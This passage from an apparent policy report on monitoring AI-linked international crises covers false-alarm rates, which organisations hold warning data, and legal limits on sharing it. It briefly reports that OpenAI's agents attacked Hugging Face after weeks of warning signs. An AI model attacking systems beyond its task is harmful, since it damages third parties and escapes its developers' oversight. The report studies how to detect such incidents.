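| 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 5%, followed by an independent second check that is equally accurate | 8 | 25 | 24% |

With 200 incidents a year, the monitor in the first row would raise about ten false alarms a year, while a serious incident would occur once every five years. Its staff would deal with more than 50 false alarms for each real one and would soon expect every alarm to be false.

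The second check helps a great deal, but it misses one more serious incident. It also has to be independent. If the same political tension makes both the monitor and the person checking it more likely to flag incidents as serious, they will make the same mistakes. Another option is to watch only pairs of states that are already hostile. If one incident in 50 between them turned serious, about 27% of the original monitor's alarms would be real, but this approach would miss any crisis between states that had seemed friendly.

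Whether 50 false alarms are too many depends on how officials respond to them. If each one takes only an hour of an analyst's time and a phone call, the monitor is worth having. But it is dangerous if officials put forces on alert each time, because a rise in readiness is one of the signs the other side is watching for. Officials should therefore ask the other government about an alarm before they take any military step.

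A monitor could measure its false-alarm rate within a few years, but measuring how often it catches serious incidents would take much longer. If one occurred every five years, it would take 50 years to observe ten. Until then, the 90% detection rate would be a guess, although exercises and near misses could show whether it was wildly wrong.

### Who could hold the data

AI companies usually have the earliest evidence. OpenAI had signs of trouble weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Gomez and colleagues describe a "detection asymmetry" in which developers can see a danger forming but have the least incentive to report it, while those who could judge the harm cannot see what triggered it. A government could require companies to record when they discovered an intrusion and when they told the victim.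 These dates would reveal little about how a model works.

Victims are sometimes quicker. KQED reported, for example, that Hugging Face shut down the intrusion on its own. National cybersecurity agencies could collect such reports from victims and look for shared causes. They would still need other sources. Gomez and colleagues note that intelligence work, journalism and media audits uncovered the Russian influence campaigns, and that data from AI systems alone would not have revealed them.

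Only the intelligence agencies can count reports that contain unlabelled AI conclusions. Their inspectors general could check a random sample each year and publish the share that broke the rules without revealing secrets. Defence ministries hold the hotline logs. Both governments keep a record of each call, so they could compare logs at a yearly meeting and agree on which calls went unanswered.

Social media companies know how far a false claim has spread and how soon users saw a correction, but outside researchers can see only part of this. Information about force readiness is the most closely guarded. Commercial satellites and public tracking of ships and aircraft reveal some movements, but not whether a crew has orders to fire.

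The law allows some of this information to be shared. California can pass incident reports to the federal government, but it must weigh trade secrets and national security first. According to Arnold and Llerena, the EU's act lets Brussels share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements, while some American states restrict sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI. These routes mostly connect friendly governments, so warning a rival would require something like the planned channel between Washington and Beijing.

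No single organisation is therefore likely to track every sign in the table. A university or think tank could follow public threats, expelled diplomats and some troop movements, and publish what it found. It could have followed events between India and Pakistan closely in the spring of 2025, but it would not have known about the Chinese ship until CNN reported it.
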